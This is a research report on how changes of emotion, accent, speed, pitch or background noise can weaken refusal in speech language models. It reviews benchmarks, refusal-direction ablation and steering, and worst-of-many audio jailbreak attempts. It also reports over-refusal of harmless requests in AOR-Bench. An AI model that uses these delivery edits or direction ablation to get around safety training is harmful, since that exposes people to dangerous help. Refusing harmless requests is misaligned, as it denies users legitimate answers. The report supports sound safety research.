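# Why changes in tone, accent, speed or background noise can defeat refusal in speech language models

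## How does a speech model hear a request and learn to refuse it?

A speech language model is a language model that takes audio directly as input. Research papers mostly call it a large audio-language model, or LALM. Developers train it, like any chatbot, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. But a spoken request carries the speaker's mood, accent, pace and pitch as well as the words. Researchers call these features paralinguistic variation. There is usually some noise from the room too, which this report includes under the same term for convenience.

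Because of this extra information, a model may refuse a harmful request in a plain voice but answer the same words when the speaker sounds angry, talks faster or stands in a noisy place, even though it still understands what was said. Researchers have three main explanations. Refusal training may have covered only text and clean synthetic speech. A change in sound may shift the model's internal representation of the request, which is called representation drift. The third explanation is that audio may connect only weakly to the internal signal that triggers a refusal. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the models process sound and where their refusals come from.

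### From sound wave to first word

Several experiments on refusal in speech use Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model processes a recording. The system resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements per second and converts it into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the speech encoder converts this chart into vectors (lists of numbers), one for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound. A four-second request has 64,000 measurements, which become 400 columns and then about 100 vectors.

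Qwen Team built this encoder starting from that of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which was trained on 680,000 hours of speech. *Whisper-AuT* (2026), a paper on improving Whisper's encoder, notes that audio language models typically rely on it. The encoder retains information about delivery, even though a speech recogniser has to find the same words whoever is speaking. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, fitted simple linear formulas to Whisper's last layer and recovered 96% of the variation in sound energy and 67% of the variation in pitch.

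The projector, a smaller component, then converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can read. The 100 audio vectors join the vectors for any written text, such as the operator's instructions, in a single sequence. This sequence enters the backbone, the text language model that generates the reply. Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone has 28 layers. It keeps a running vector, called the activation, at every position in the sequence, and each layer adds to it, partly by copying information from other positions. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the last position into a score for every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and uses these scores to pick the first token of the reply. A separate network then converts the reply's text into speech.

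The first word deserves attention because refusals are so stereotyped. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, collected 300 refusals from Qwen2.5-Omni, and every one opened with "I'm". None of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". They therefore measure a model's lean toward refusal from the first-token scores alone:

$$G(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(x)}$$

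Here $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ after request $x$, $R$ is a fixed list of refusal openers such as "Sorry", and $C$ is a list of compliant ones such as "Sure". A positive $G$ means the model leans toward refusing. Calculating $G$ takes little compute, and its sign matched an automated judge's reading of the full reply in 81% of 180 cases. But $G$ only covers the first word, and a reply can open with a refusal and then comply, or the reverse.

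### What a cascade throws away

Older voice assistants used a cascaded system, in which one program transcribed the speech, a text model answered the transcript, and another program read the answer aloud. Two OpenAI engineers, Uberti and Malkani (2026), recall in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that this sequence added delay and ignored cues such as tone and pacing. Ignoring those cues helps protect refusal. If an angry recording and a calm one produce the same transcript, the text model receives identical input, so delivery can affect its answer only by causing a transcription error. Developers can also inspect the text between steps, which is one reason OpenAI still offers a cascade in *Voice agents*, its guide for developers, alongside models that process audio directly.

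In a direct model the calm and the angry recording give different vectors, and every layer of the backbone works on those differences.

Some direct models nonetheless behave much like cascades. Billa compared three open speech models, each with a cascade that paired Whisper with the same backbone, so any disagreement had to come from how they handled audio. Ultravox, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, agreed almost perfectly with its cascade when sorting news stories by topic (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Billa also decoded Ultravox's intermediate activations as though they were output, and found words from the transcript in the late layers. Qwen2-Audio, an older Alibaba model, diverged more from its cascade, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that need only the words.

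If refusal depended only on this inner transcript, delivery would hardly matter as long as the model recognized the words. But none of Billa's tasks involved refusal, and tone may still affect other decisions in a model that sorts news by its transcript.

Noise can corrupt the words of a request as well as change the sound around them. Billa found that cascades with Whisper lost less accuracy than direct models when other voices babbled in the background. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the opposite with Qwen2.5-Omni, which beat a cascade with a roughly matched backbone at every noise level, and by the widest margin in the heaviest noise. So neither design always handles noise better. When a model fails to refuse a noisy request, the failure is weak evidence about refusal until someone has checked that the model understood the request.

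### Refusal training, and how a speech model comes by it

The simplest form of refusal training is imitation. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, mix them with ordinary requests and good answers, and adjust the model to make the target replies more probable. In symbols, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

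where $x$ is the request, $y$ the target reply, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to each next token. It takes surprisingly little. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training mix, and that was often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. The ordinary requests have a job as well: as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains, they preserve the model's general abilities and its willingness to answer harmless questions.

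Other training methods reward good behaviour or teach the model to prefer one reply over another, and the choice of method has large effects. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three text models by imitation alone, by imitation with written reasoning about why a request is harmful, and by preference between pairs of replies. Before any such training, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 65.5% of the time on a set of harmful prompts, some of them disguised. Imitation alone reduced this to 34.3%, imitation with reasoning to 6.7% and preference training to 1.2%. The preference-trained model also refused about a third of a set of harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

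Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this training teaches a model a boundary between requests to answer in full and requests to reject. They consider the boundary brittle because it depends on how harmful a request looks, and a small rewording can move a request across it. With GPT-5, OpenAI changed to a reward equal to the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, which lets a model offer general, harmless information where it once refused outright. Counting apologies is therefore a less reliable way to measure such a model's safety.

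In these recipes the request $x$ is text. A speech model mostly learns to refuse by inheriting the behavior from a text model. Qwen Team started with the parameters of Qwen2.5, a text model, and held them fixed while training first the projector and then the encoder on pairs of audio and text. This pushes the audio vectors toward something the text model can already use. Only in the next stage did Qwen Team train all the parameters, on a mixture that included about 300 billion tokens of audio data. If a spoken request ends up close enough to its written version, the model will refuse it because of its text training, without anyone having to record harmful speech. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) gives a practical reason for relying on this. Unsafe examples are much harder to collect in images or video than in text, so models that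 accept several kinds of input typically get little safety training beyond what the backbone already had.

Refusal learned from text can carry over well to speech under easy conditions. OpenAI had a speech synthesiser read its written safety tests aloud to GPT-4o. The model avoided unsafe content in 95% of the text cases and 93% of the audio cases, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The *System Card* also warns that synthetic speech may not represent the intonations, background noise and cross-talk of real use.

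Some newer systems match this description less closely. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni mixes text and audio from early in its pretraining. Its encoder, which Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) says was trained from scratch, outputs only one vector per 160 milliseconds (25 for a four-second request, compared with 100 before). OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its current voice models to respond safely in their own right and that testers also tried audio-specific perturbations on them. It adds that when a voice model passes harder work to another model, the result reflects that other model's safety training. Most of what researchers know about how speech models work internally comes from the older, open designs and may only partly apply to these systems.

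### The refusal direction

Inside a text model, refusal leaves a simple trace. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, discovered it in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, recorded the activations just after the end of the instruction, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this is the refusal direction:

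$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Each $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is a mean activation at one layer and one position. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate for every layer and several positions, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate test instructions. For any new request with activation $\mathbf{h}$, the projection

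$$p(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{r}$$

measures how far that activation lies along the direction. A high value resembles the typical harmful request, a low one the typical harmless request.

Suppose a model's activations have two components instead of the thousands in a real model, and average (6, 4) for harmful requests and (3, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\mathbf{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average projects to 6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.8 and the harmless average to 1.8. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the projection is above the midpoint, 4.3.

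Suppose somebody speaks a harmful request in a plain voice and the activation is (6, 3). The projection is 6.0, and the model refuses. A change of accent moves the activation to (10, 0). This shift has length 5, the same as the distance between the two averages, but the projection is still 6.0 because the shift is at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. An angry voice instead moves the original activation to (4.2, 0.6). This shift has length 3, but it points directly opposite to $\mathbf{r}$, so the projection drops to 3.0 and the model answers. The effect of a shift on refusal therefore depends on its direction as well as its length.

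Later work has shown that a single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that the direction changes with the training method even on the same base model. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A speech model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. The formula's contrast between harmful and harmless prompts can blend these two directions.

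Projections onto a refusal direction are hard to compare across kinds of input. D'Incà and colleagues took refusal directions from text and applied them to images. The directions carried over, but in the raw activations both safe and unsafe images projected strongly onto refusal because they were images. The two groups separated only after the researchers subtracted the average activation for images of random colours. Speech could also add a constant offset, in either direction, so a raw difference between spoken and written requests may come from the kind of input rather than from refusal.

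### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a model's activations. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise a speaker's age group, gender and emotion at each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni and of Kimi-Audio, another open speech model. The probes did well in layers 0 to 6, but their accuracy fell at layer 7 and was close to chance by the end. Probes for the meaning of a command began to succeed at layer 7. Information about delivery therefore reaches the backbone in these models but becomes harder to detect in later layers. In Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, Billa could still recover some of the information about pitch, and most of the information about energy, at the last layer.

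A successful probe is no evidence that the model uses the information. To show use, researchers have to intervene, and there are two standard ways. Ablation removes a component from the activation and steering adds one:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{ablated}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the steering. In the invented example, ablating the plain spoken request (6, 3) leaves (2.4, −1.8), whose projection is zero. Steering the average harmless request (3, 0) with $\alpha$ = 5 gives (6, 4), the average harmful one. When Arditi and colleagues tried both on real models, ablation largely stopped the models from refusing, and steering made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga.

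Probes and interventions can give very different results. Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly at an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, but ablating the direction at that layer alone hardly changed the model's tendency to refuse.

Interventions need controls as well. When Billa erased the directions for pitch and energy, accuracy at recognising emotion fell by 3.1 percentage points in Ultravox and 18.0 in Qwen2-Audio. Erasing a larger set of random directions lowered each model's accuracy by more than 20 points, so the task is fragile to almost any disturbance, and Billa advises caution in concluding that Qwen2-Audio makes more use of delivery. Ablation can also miss a real dependence, because later layers may rebuild what an earlier one lost. Steering can suggest a dependence that the model doesn't normally have, because a change strong enough to cause a refusal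 may be unlike anything the model produces by itself.

### What the three explanations predict

The explanations overlap, and some experiments cannot separate them. If training on varied speech restores refusal, that fits a gap in the training data, but the training might also have worked by reducing drift or by strengthening the link from audio to refusal. Similarly, a low projection onto the refusal direction can result from either a weak link or drift against that direction.

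Plain speech helps to distinguish a weak link from drift. If the link is weak, the refusal signal should already be lower for a plain spoken request than for the same request in writing. The resulting difference in refusal is the speech–text gap. Drift involves a further loss when the delivery changes but the words stay the same, which is called the delivery effect. A model could have both problems.

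| Explanation | Proposed fault | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the data | Refusal training covered text and clean synthetic speech only | Training on varied speech repairs refusal |
| Representation drift | A change in sound moves the request's internal representation | Larger shifts go with more failures |
| Weak link | Audio connects poorly to the refusal direction | The model registers the harm, but its projection on the refusal direction is low |

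## How much does changing only the delivery weaken refusal?

Comparing a written request with an angry recording of it mixes the speech–text gap with the delivery effect. A plain recording of the same words separates the two. Let $N$ be the non-refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model does not meet with a refusal phrase. Then

$$N_{\text{angry}} - N_{\text{text}} = \underbrace{(N_{\text{plain}} - N_{\text{text}})}_{\text{speech–text gap}} + \underbrace{(N_{\text{angry}} - N_{\text{plain}})}_{\text{delivery effect}}$$

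Either term can be negative, because some models refuse spoken requests more readily than written ones, or requests in an emotional voice more readily than those in a plain voice.

### Emotional voices

In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), Feng, Liu and colleagues measured all three rates on eight open models and two of Google's Gemini models. They started from AdvBench, a public set of 520 openly harmful written requests averaging about 12 words each. A speech synthesiser read every request in the same speaker's voice, once neutrally and then in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness) at three intensities each, producing 8,320 clips. At least three annotators listened to each emotional clip, and the team synthesised it again until the annotators all agreed on its emotion and intensity.

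The table gives non-refusal rates in per cent and differences in percentage points. The last column covers the five emotions, from the lowest non-refusal rate to the highest.

| Model | Text | Plain speech | Speech–text gap | Delivery effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0 | 6.9 | +6.0 | −4.0 to −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.3 to +0.3 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.7 | 2.9 | +0.2 | −1.2 to +1.1 |
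| SALMONN 7B | 19.8 | 82.7 | +62.9 | +2.6 to +8.6 |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4 | 79.6 | +49.2 | −8.1 to −2.8 |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.3 | 84.2 | +27.9 | −6.2 to −4.5 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.8 | 34.6 | +25.8 | −12.3 to −3.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2 | 5.2 | +4.0 | −0.6 to +18.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 2.9 | 3.7 | +0.8 | +0.1 to +1.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 1.9 | 8.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 to +4.6 |

SALMONN 7B's non-refusal rate rises from 19.8% with text to 91.3% with angry speech, but most of that increase comes from switching to a neutral voice, which adds 62.9 points. Anger adds another 8.6. For MiniCPM-o, anger accounts for most of the increase. Its non-refusal rate rises from 1.2% with text to 5.2% with a neutral voice and 23.7% with an angry one. Qwen2.5-Omni refuses spoken requests slightly more often than written ones, whatever the emotion.

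In four models (Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN 13B, Typhoon-audio and SpeechGPT), plain speech had the highest non-refusal rate of all six voices, so every emotion made a refusal more likely. Averaged over the ten models, the non-refusal rate is 18 points higher for plain speech than for text, and 0.6 points lower for emotional speech than for plain speech. The second difference is an average of increases in some models and decreases in others, and the effect of anger on MiniCPM-o is far too large to be chance. But emotion weakens refusal only in particular models, and Feng and colleagues found no emotion that was worst for every model.

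Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. Qwen2.5-Omni failed to refuse 2 of 1,560 angry clips and 11 of 1,560 happy ones, and a difference of nine clips is weak evidence for ranking the emotions.

### Non-refusals that contain no harm

Feng and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I am sorry". Any other reply counted as a failure to refuse, even if it was irrelevant or incoherent, so they also had GPT-4o judge whether each reply followed the request and contained harmful information. The harmful-answer rate is the share of requests that got a reply meeting both criteria.

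For SALMONN 7B, the non-refusal rate and the harmful-answer rate give very different results. The model refused only 9% of requests in angry speech but gave harmful answers to just 22.3%, so at least three quarters of its non-refusals contained no harm. The harmful-answer rate was higher for plain speech (34.2%) and about the same for written text (23.7%) as for angry speech. By this measure, the gap between plain speech and text is 10.6 points rather than 62.9, and anger makes the model safer. Anger still raises MiniCPM-o's harmful-answer rate, from 3.3% to 8.0%, but this rise of 4.7 points is much smaller than the 18.5-point rise in non-refusal. In five of the ten models, plain speech drew fewer harmful answers than text did.

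Phrase matching can also count a harmful reply as safe, because a reply can contain both an apology and harmful instructions. By this measure, Typhoon-audio refused more often for every emotion than for plain speech, but it also gave more harmful answers for every emotion (67.5% to 71.8%, compared with 64.0%).

Automated judges also make mistakes. In *SARSteer*, a paper about a defence for speech models, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) had people label 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge had labelled 226 of them unsafe, but the human raters found 43 of those harmless. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to related but safe material, such as why the request was dangerous. The judge made the opposite mistake only three times. By contrast, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, used a judge that ignored any reply under 50 words. Three volunteers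 counted more harmful answers than that judge did for every model, by 0.4 to about 4.5 percentage points.

A judge that is equally harsh on every recording has little effect on a comparison between deliveries, because most of the error cancels. The error is a bigger problem when an edit to the audio also changes the style of the replies. If noise leads a model to give shorter answers, or to add more explanation after a refusal, the judge's error will differ between the noisy and clean recordings.

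### Whether stronger emotion does more damage

In the emotion study, Feng and colleagues report that most models give harmful answers most often at medium intensity, and they suggest that subtle, natural variation may be more dangerous than exaggerated cues. For each model, they compared the three intensity levels of the emotion with the highest harmful-answer rate.

The paper's figures support the claim that medium intensity is worst for five of the ten models: Qwen2-Audio, DeSTA2.5-Audio, Typhoon-audio, SpeechGPT and Gemini-2.0-flash. Low intensity was worst for both SALMONN models, and high intensity was worst for MiniCPM-o and Gemini-1.5-flash. Qwen2.5-Omni had the same rate at every level. If each of the three levels were equally likely to be worst for the other nine models, medium would be worst for five or more of them about one time in seven.

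The margins are also small. Qwen2-Audio gave 18 harmful answers out of 520 at medium sadness, 13 at high and 12 at low. The two largest swings in the data both contradict the claim. SALMONN 13B gave harmful answers to 88.1% of the mildly disgusted clips and 72.3% of the moderately disgusted ones. MiniCPM-o's rates were 3.5% for mild anger, 3.7% for medium and 16.9% for strong. Its rate for plain speech was 3.3%, so only strong anger had much effect.

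### Noise, speed, pitch and accent

Cheng and colleagues tested more than emotional delivery. They turned 4,700 written questions into synthetic speech and made 20 edited versions of each recording. The edits fall into seven kinds: louder emphasis, speed, intonation, pitch, background noise, a celebrity's accent, and laughter or screaming. They counted an answer as harmful if an automated judge flagged it and it had at least 50 words. The table covers only the openly harmful requests (2,497 for most models). It shows the rate of harmful answers, with the lowest and highest change that any single edit produced.

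| Model | Plain speech (%) | Change under 20 edits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5 | −13.6 to +4.0 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1 | −13.6 to +0.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | −7.7 to +1.1 |
| SALMONN 7B | 31.4 | −27.6 to +21.4 |
| SALMONN 13B | 31.3 | −22.9 to +28.6 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7 | −0.5 to +5.6 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6 | −2.2 to +5.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2 | −8.1 to +7.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7 | −0.4 to +1.5 |

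The two SALMONN models account for nearly all the large increases in harmful answers. Eighteen of the 20 edits raised the 13B version's harmful-answer rate, and background noise raised it by 22 to 29 points. Faster speech had opposite effects on the two models, raising the 7B version's rate by 14.3 points and lowering the 13B version's by 22.9.

Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, gave fewer harmful answers under 19 of the 20 edits. The researchers tested GPT-4o-Audio on smaller samples to save money. Its largest rise in harmful answers was 1.7 percentage points (four requests out of 237), on a separate set of questions whose harm is less explicit.

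BLSP's rate of harmful answers stayed within five points of the original under 15 of the 20 edits. Such a small effect is reassuring only if the model reliably refuses the plain recordings, and BLSP gives a harmful answer to nearly half of them, so there was much less refusal for an edit to remove.

Strong anger raised MiniCPM-o's harmful-answer rate in the first study, while laughter and screams lowered it by 6.8 and 8.1 points in the second. Both manipulations are called "emotion", but they have little in common. Anger changes how the whole sentence is spoken, while laughter and screams are added sounds that are not words. Cheng and colleagues connect the differences between models to how much each model's later layers separate edited recordings from plain ones, which supports representation drift as an explanation.

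### Tests that found almost nothing

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies requests disguised by rewording. It also includes two controls that left the harmful request undisguised and varied only the voice. In the first, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 5% of requests in writing, 6% in plain speech and 6% in an authoritative tone, and every model tested stayed below 10%. In the second, an urgent tone raised the rate from 1.0% to 1.6% in GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% in Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a test set of 300 requests, those increases amount to about two and four more harmful answers.

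The paper's main text presents the urgent tone in these controls as proof that delivery alone can work as an attack, but the conclusion in its appendix is that tone alone is not enough. The numbers fit the appendix's conclusion better.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar check on Qwen2-Audio with 200 recordings from Jailbreak-AudioBench, 50 for each condition. The model gave one harmful answer to the unedited clips, none to the accented or emphasised ones, and two to those with laughter. They conclude that such features have little to do with safety. Fifty clips per condition are too few to support that conclusion, since zero failures in 50 clips is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. They also tested a model whose harmful-answer rate had fallen under almost every edit in the larger study, so a null result was likely.

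The choice of requests helps explain why some studies find large effects and others none. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 16.8% of the plain recordings of openly harmful requests in Jailbreak-AudioBench, but to only three of the 200 clips in this smaller test, which were all from AdvBench. The requests in AdvBench are blatant, and a model with decent safety training refuses nearly all of them. Their projections onto the refusal direction may be so far above the point where refusal begins that an edit could shift the model's internal state a fair distance without changing any answers.

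On the 2,203 less explicit questions in Jailbreak-AudioBench, the largest rise for any edit with SALMONN 13B was 9.2 points, compared with 28.6 on the explicit ones. If the explanation above were complete, the requests with subtler harm should have shown the larger rise. The judge may have found less to object to in the answers to these questions, since the rate for plain speech was also lower on them (12.9%).

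### Misheard words

If an audio edit makes a model mishear a harmful request as a harmless one, the model refuses less often but also gives fewer harmful answers, because it is answering the wrong question. Mishearing is therefore one of the first explanations to check when the non-refusal rate rises and the harmful-answer rate falls.

SALMONN 7B's replies to angry speech fit this pattern, with more non-refusals but fewer harmful answers than its replies to plain speech. Mishearing might also explain some of the large falls in attack success rate in Jailbreak-AudioBench, where one pitch edit cut SpeechGPT's rate from 14.1% to about 0.5% and changes of intonation lowered SALMONN 7B's by 25 percentage points or more. Better refusal would also lower the rate. Asking each model to repeat the request before scoring its answer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

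A model has to understand at least part of a request to answer it harmfully, so mishearing is a less likely explanation for a rise in harmful answers than for a rise in non-refusal. The rises in harmful answers from SALMONN 13B under background noise and from MiniCPM-o under strong anger are therefore better evidence that delivery weakens refusal than any change in non-refusal alone.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the problem in advance by running every synthetic clip through the speech recogniser Whisper and discarding those with more than 5% of the words wrong. The filter removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, but at most 5.3% for any variety of Chinese, so some of the accents most likely to cause trouble are slightly under-represented in what remains. A clean transcript from Whisper also does not guarantee that another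 model recognised the same words.

### Newer models

*VoxSafeBench* provides the best evidence here on recent systems, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It presents the same harmful requests as text, clean speech, and varied speech that mixes accents, ages, emotions and some background sound. The tests cover English and Chinese. A judge model checks whether each reply avoids harmful details and either refuses or redirects the user to safe help.

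In English, refusal barely changed between clean and varied speech. It fell by at most 0.7 points in any of the eight model variants and rose slightly in two. In Chinese it fell in all eight, by between 0.4 and 3.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest drop, from 88.1% to 84.7%, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o-Audio each dropped 2.5 points. The eight results are not independent because the models all heard the same clips, but the consistent drop in Chinese suggests a small but real effect.

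The speech–text gap was also small, and models often refused more in speech than in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the harmful requests in written English and 92.1% in clean speech. Of the seven variants that accepted both kinds of input, five refused more often in English speech than in English text. None of these models had the gaps of 25 points or more seen in SALMONN, Typhoon-audio and SpeechGPT.

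Rewording a request weakens refusal far more than changing the voice does. When Wang and colleagues disguised the written English requests with standard jailbreak techniques, Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate dropped from 82.5% to 24.3%. The rate was similar, at 29.4%, when the disguised requests were spoken.

The main weakness of this result is that it averages over many kinds of delivery. If one clip in ten were angry and anger raised a model's failure rate by 18 points, as it raised MiniCPM-o's non-refusal rate, the average would rise by only 1.8 points. An 18-point weakness to one kind of delivery could therefore go unnoticed in the Chinese results, and a slightly smaller one in the English results. The figures do rule out a general collapse of refusal whenever speech isn't clean.

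### The worst of many tries

The most striking figures in this field come from counting a request as a success for the attacker if any one of its edited variants draws a harmful answer. Cheng and colleagues made 32 such variants of each of 262 requests. Counted this way, the attack success rate rose from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio, from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio, and from 3.4% to 47.7% for VITA-1.5.

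Repeated tries raise such a rate even when the edits do nothing. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p$ at 2% and 32 tries, $P$ is about 48%. With GPT-4o-Audio's original 0.7%, $P$ is about 20%, more than twice the 8.4% that the researchers observed. So the rise from 0.7% to 8.4% is not, on its own, evidence that edited speech is more dangerous than plain speech.

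The formula overestimates the effect of chance because tries on the same request are not independent. Some requests are so blatant that a model refuses every variant, while others succeed almost every time. For Qwen2-Audio, the formula predicts 99%, about double the actual rate. The effect of chance lies between the single-try rate and the formula's prediction.

A fair control would also give the plain recording 32 tries. If the model picks its words with some randomness, running the same clip 32 times is enough. If it always gives the same reply to the same input, the control could use 32 changes too slight for a listener to notice. If changing the delivery defeated refusal more often than this control did, the difference would be due to delivery.

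The worst-of-32 figure still matters for security, because a real attacker can keep trying, but it does little to explain why any one attempt worked. The same problem affects the ranges in the two tables above to a lesser degree, since the highest of 20 noisy differences will usually be above zero. With about 2,500 requests, luck could produce a rise of a point or two, which is enough to explain Qwen2-Audio's rise but far too little to explain SALMONN's.

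### Harmless requests

Delivery also changes how often models refuse requests they should answer. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) pairs speech that sounds harmful by itself with background audio that makes it innocent, such as the sounds of an emergency response. Human raters judged 92% of a sample harmful without the background and 95% harmless with it. Twelve models wrongly refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these requests, with Gemini 3 Flash at 43.8% and OpenAI's GPT-Audio at 42.8%.

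The researchers then varied the speaker's speed, emotion and gender while keeping the words and the background fixed. They found no consistent pattern across models. Faster speech led Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to refuse more and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni to refuse less. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of the requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one. Compared with a neutral voice, a happy voice lowered Qwen3-Omni's refusal rate by about five percentage points but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's by almost three.

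These results matter for harmful requests because a drop in refusal can happen in two ways. A change of voice might make harmful and harmless requests harder for the model to tell apart, moving the two groups closer together along the refusal direction. Or it might make the model slightly more willing to answer everything, shifting both groups down that direction by the same amount. Distinguishing these cases requires testing both harmful and harmless requests in the same set of voices. If refusals fell equally for both, the problem would be a misplaced threshold rather than a failure to detect harm.

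In other tests, models adjust too little to delivery. Wang and colleagues also wrote requests that are harmless as text but call for caution because of who is speaking, such as a child who asks how to use a power drill. They reminded every model beforehand that the voice and background might matter, but GPT-4o-Audio still gave direct instructions to every child. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's age into account in 39.5% of cases, and in 85.0% when the researchers added a written note that the speaker was a child. When asked directly whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult, Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 83.1% of the time. Qwen3-Omni answered correctly 90.0% of the time but adjusted its advice in 0.5% of cases.

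Anger produced a different result. When an angry speaker asked about a dangerous tool, Gemini 3 Pro responded to the anger in 16.3% of cases, and adding a written note describing the anger raised this only to 32.0%. Most of the failure therefore has little to do with sound, because the model usually did not treat anger as a reason for caution even with the note.

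## Was refusal trained on speech that is too clean?

Few recordings exist of people asking for help with serious harm, but written collections of such requests are easy to find. A developer can therefore teach a speech model to refuse by training it on written requests read aloud by a speech synthesiser. Synthetic voices are usually fluent and calm, with no background noise. A model whose refusal training used only such voices may not refuse the same words from an angry speaker or on a noisy street.

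To put the last step more precisely, let $a_d(x)$ be a recording of request $x$ in delivery $d$, and let $D$ be the range of deliveries in the safety data. Imitation training on speech then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid a_d(x))\big]$$

where $y$ is the target reply, a refusal if $x$ is harmful. The formula puts no constraint on replies to deliveries outside $D$. Models often generalise beyond their training examples, so a narrow $D$ allows failures on unusual speech without guaranteeing them.

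A speech model's general training covers far more varied sound than its refusal training. Qwen Team trained Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder on 40 million hours of audio, and the model recognises speech in 113 languages and dialects. A model could learn to understand angry or accented speech from this training without seeing examples of refusals to requests spoken that way. It would then understand a harmful request in such a voice and still answer it.

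The prediction depends on what the safety data contained. If it was all text, the model never learned to refuse speech, even in a plain voice, and should show a speech–text gap. If it included clean synthetic speech, the model should refuse plain test recordings, which are also mostly synthetic, but stop refusing when the delivery changes. In the emotion study by Feng and colleagues, SALMONN 7B had a large speech–text gap, MiniCPM-o had a large delivery effect, and Qwen2.5-Omni had neither.

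### What developers disclose

Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest description of how spoken safety data is made. For Phi-4-Multimodal, an open model, Microsoft used a speech synthesiser to turn its written safety datasets into audio. The recordings contain only voices. Microsoft also tested how well the model transcribes speakers from different demographic groups, but this measures understanding rather than refusal.

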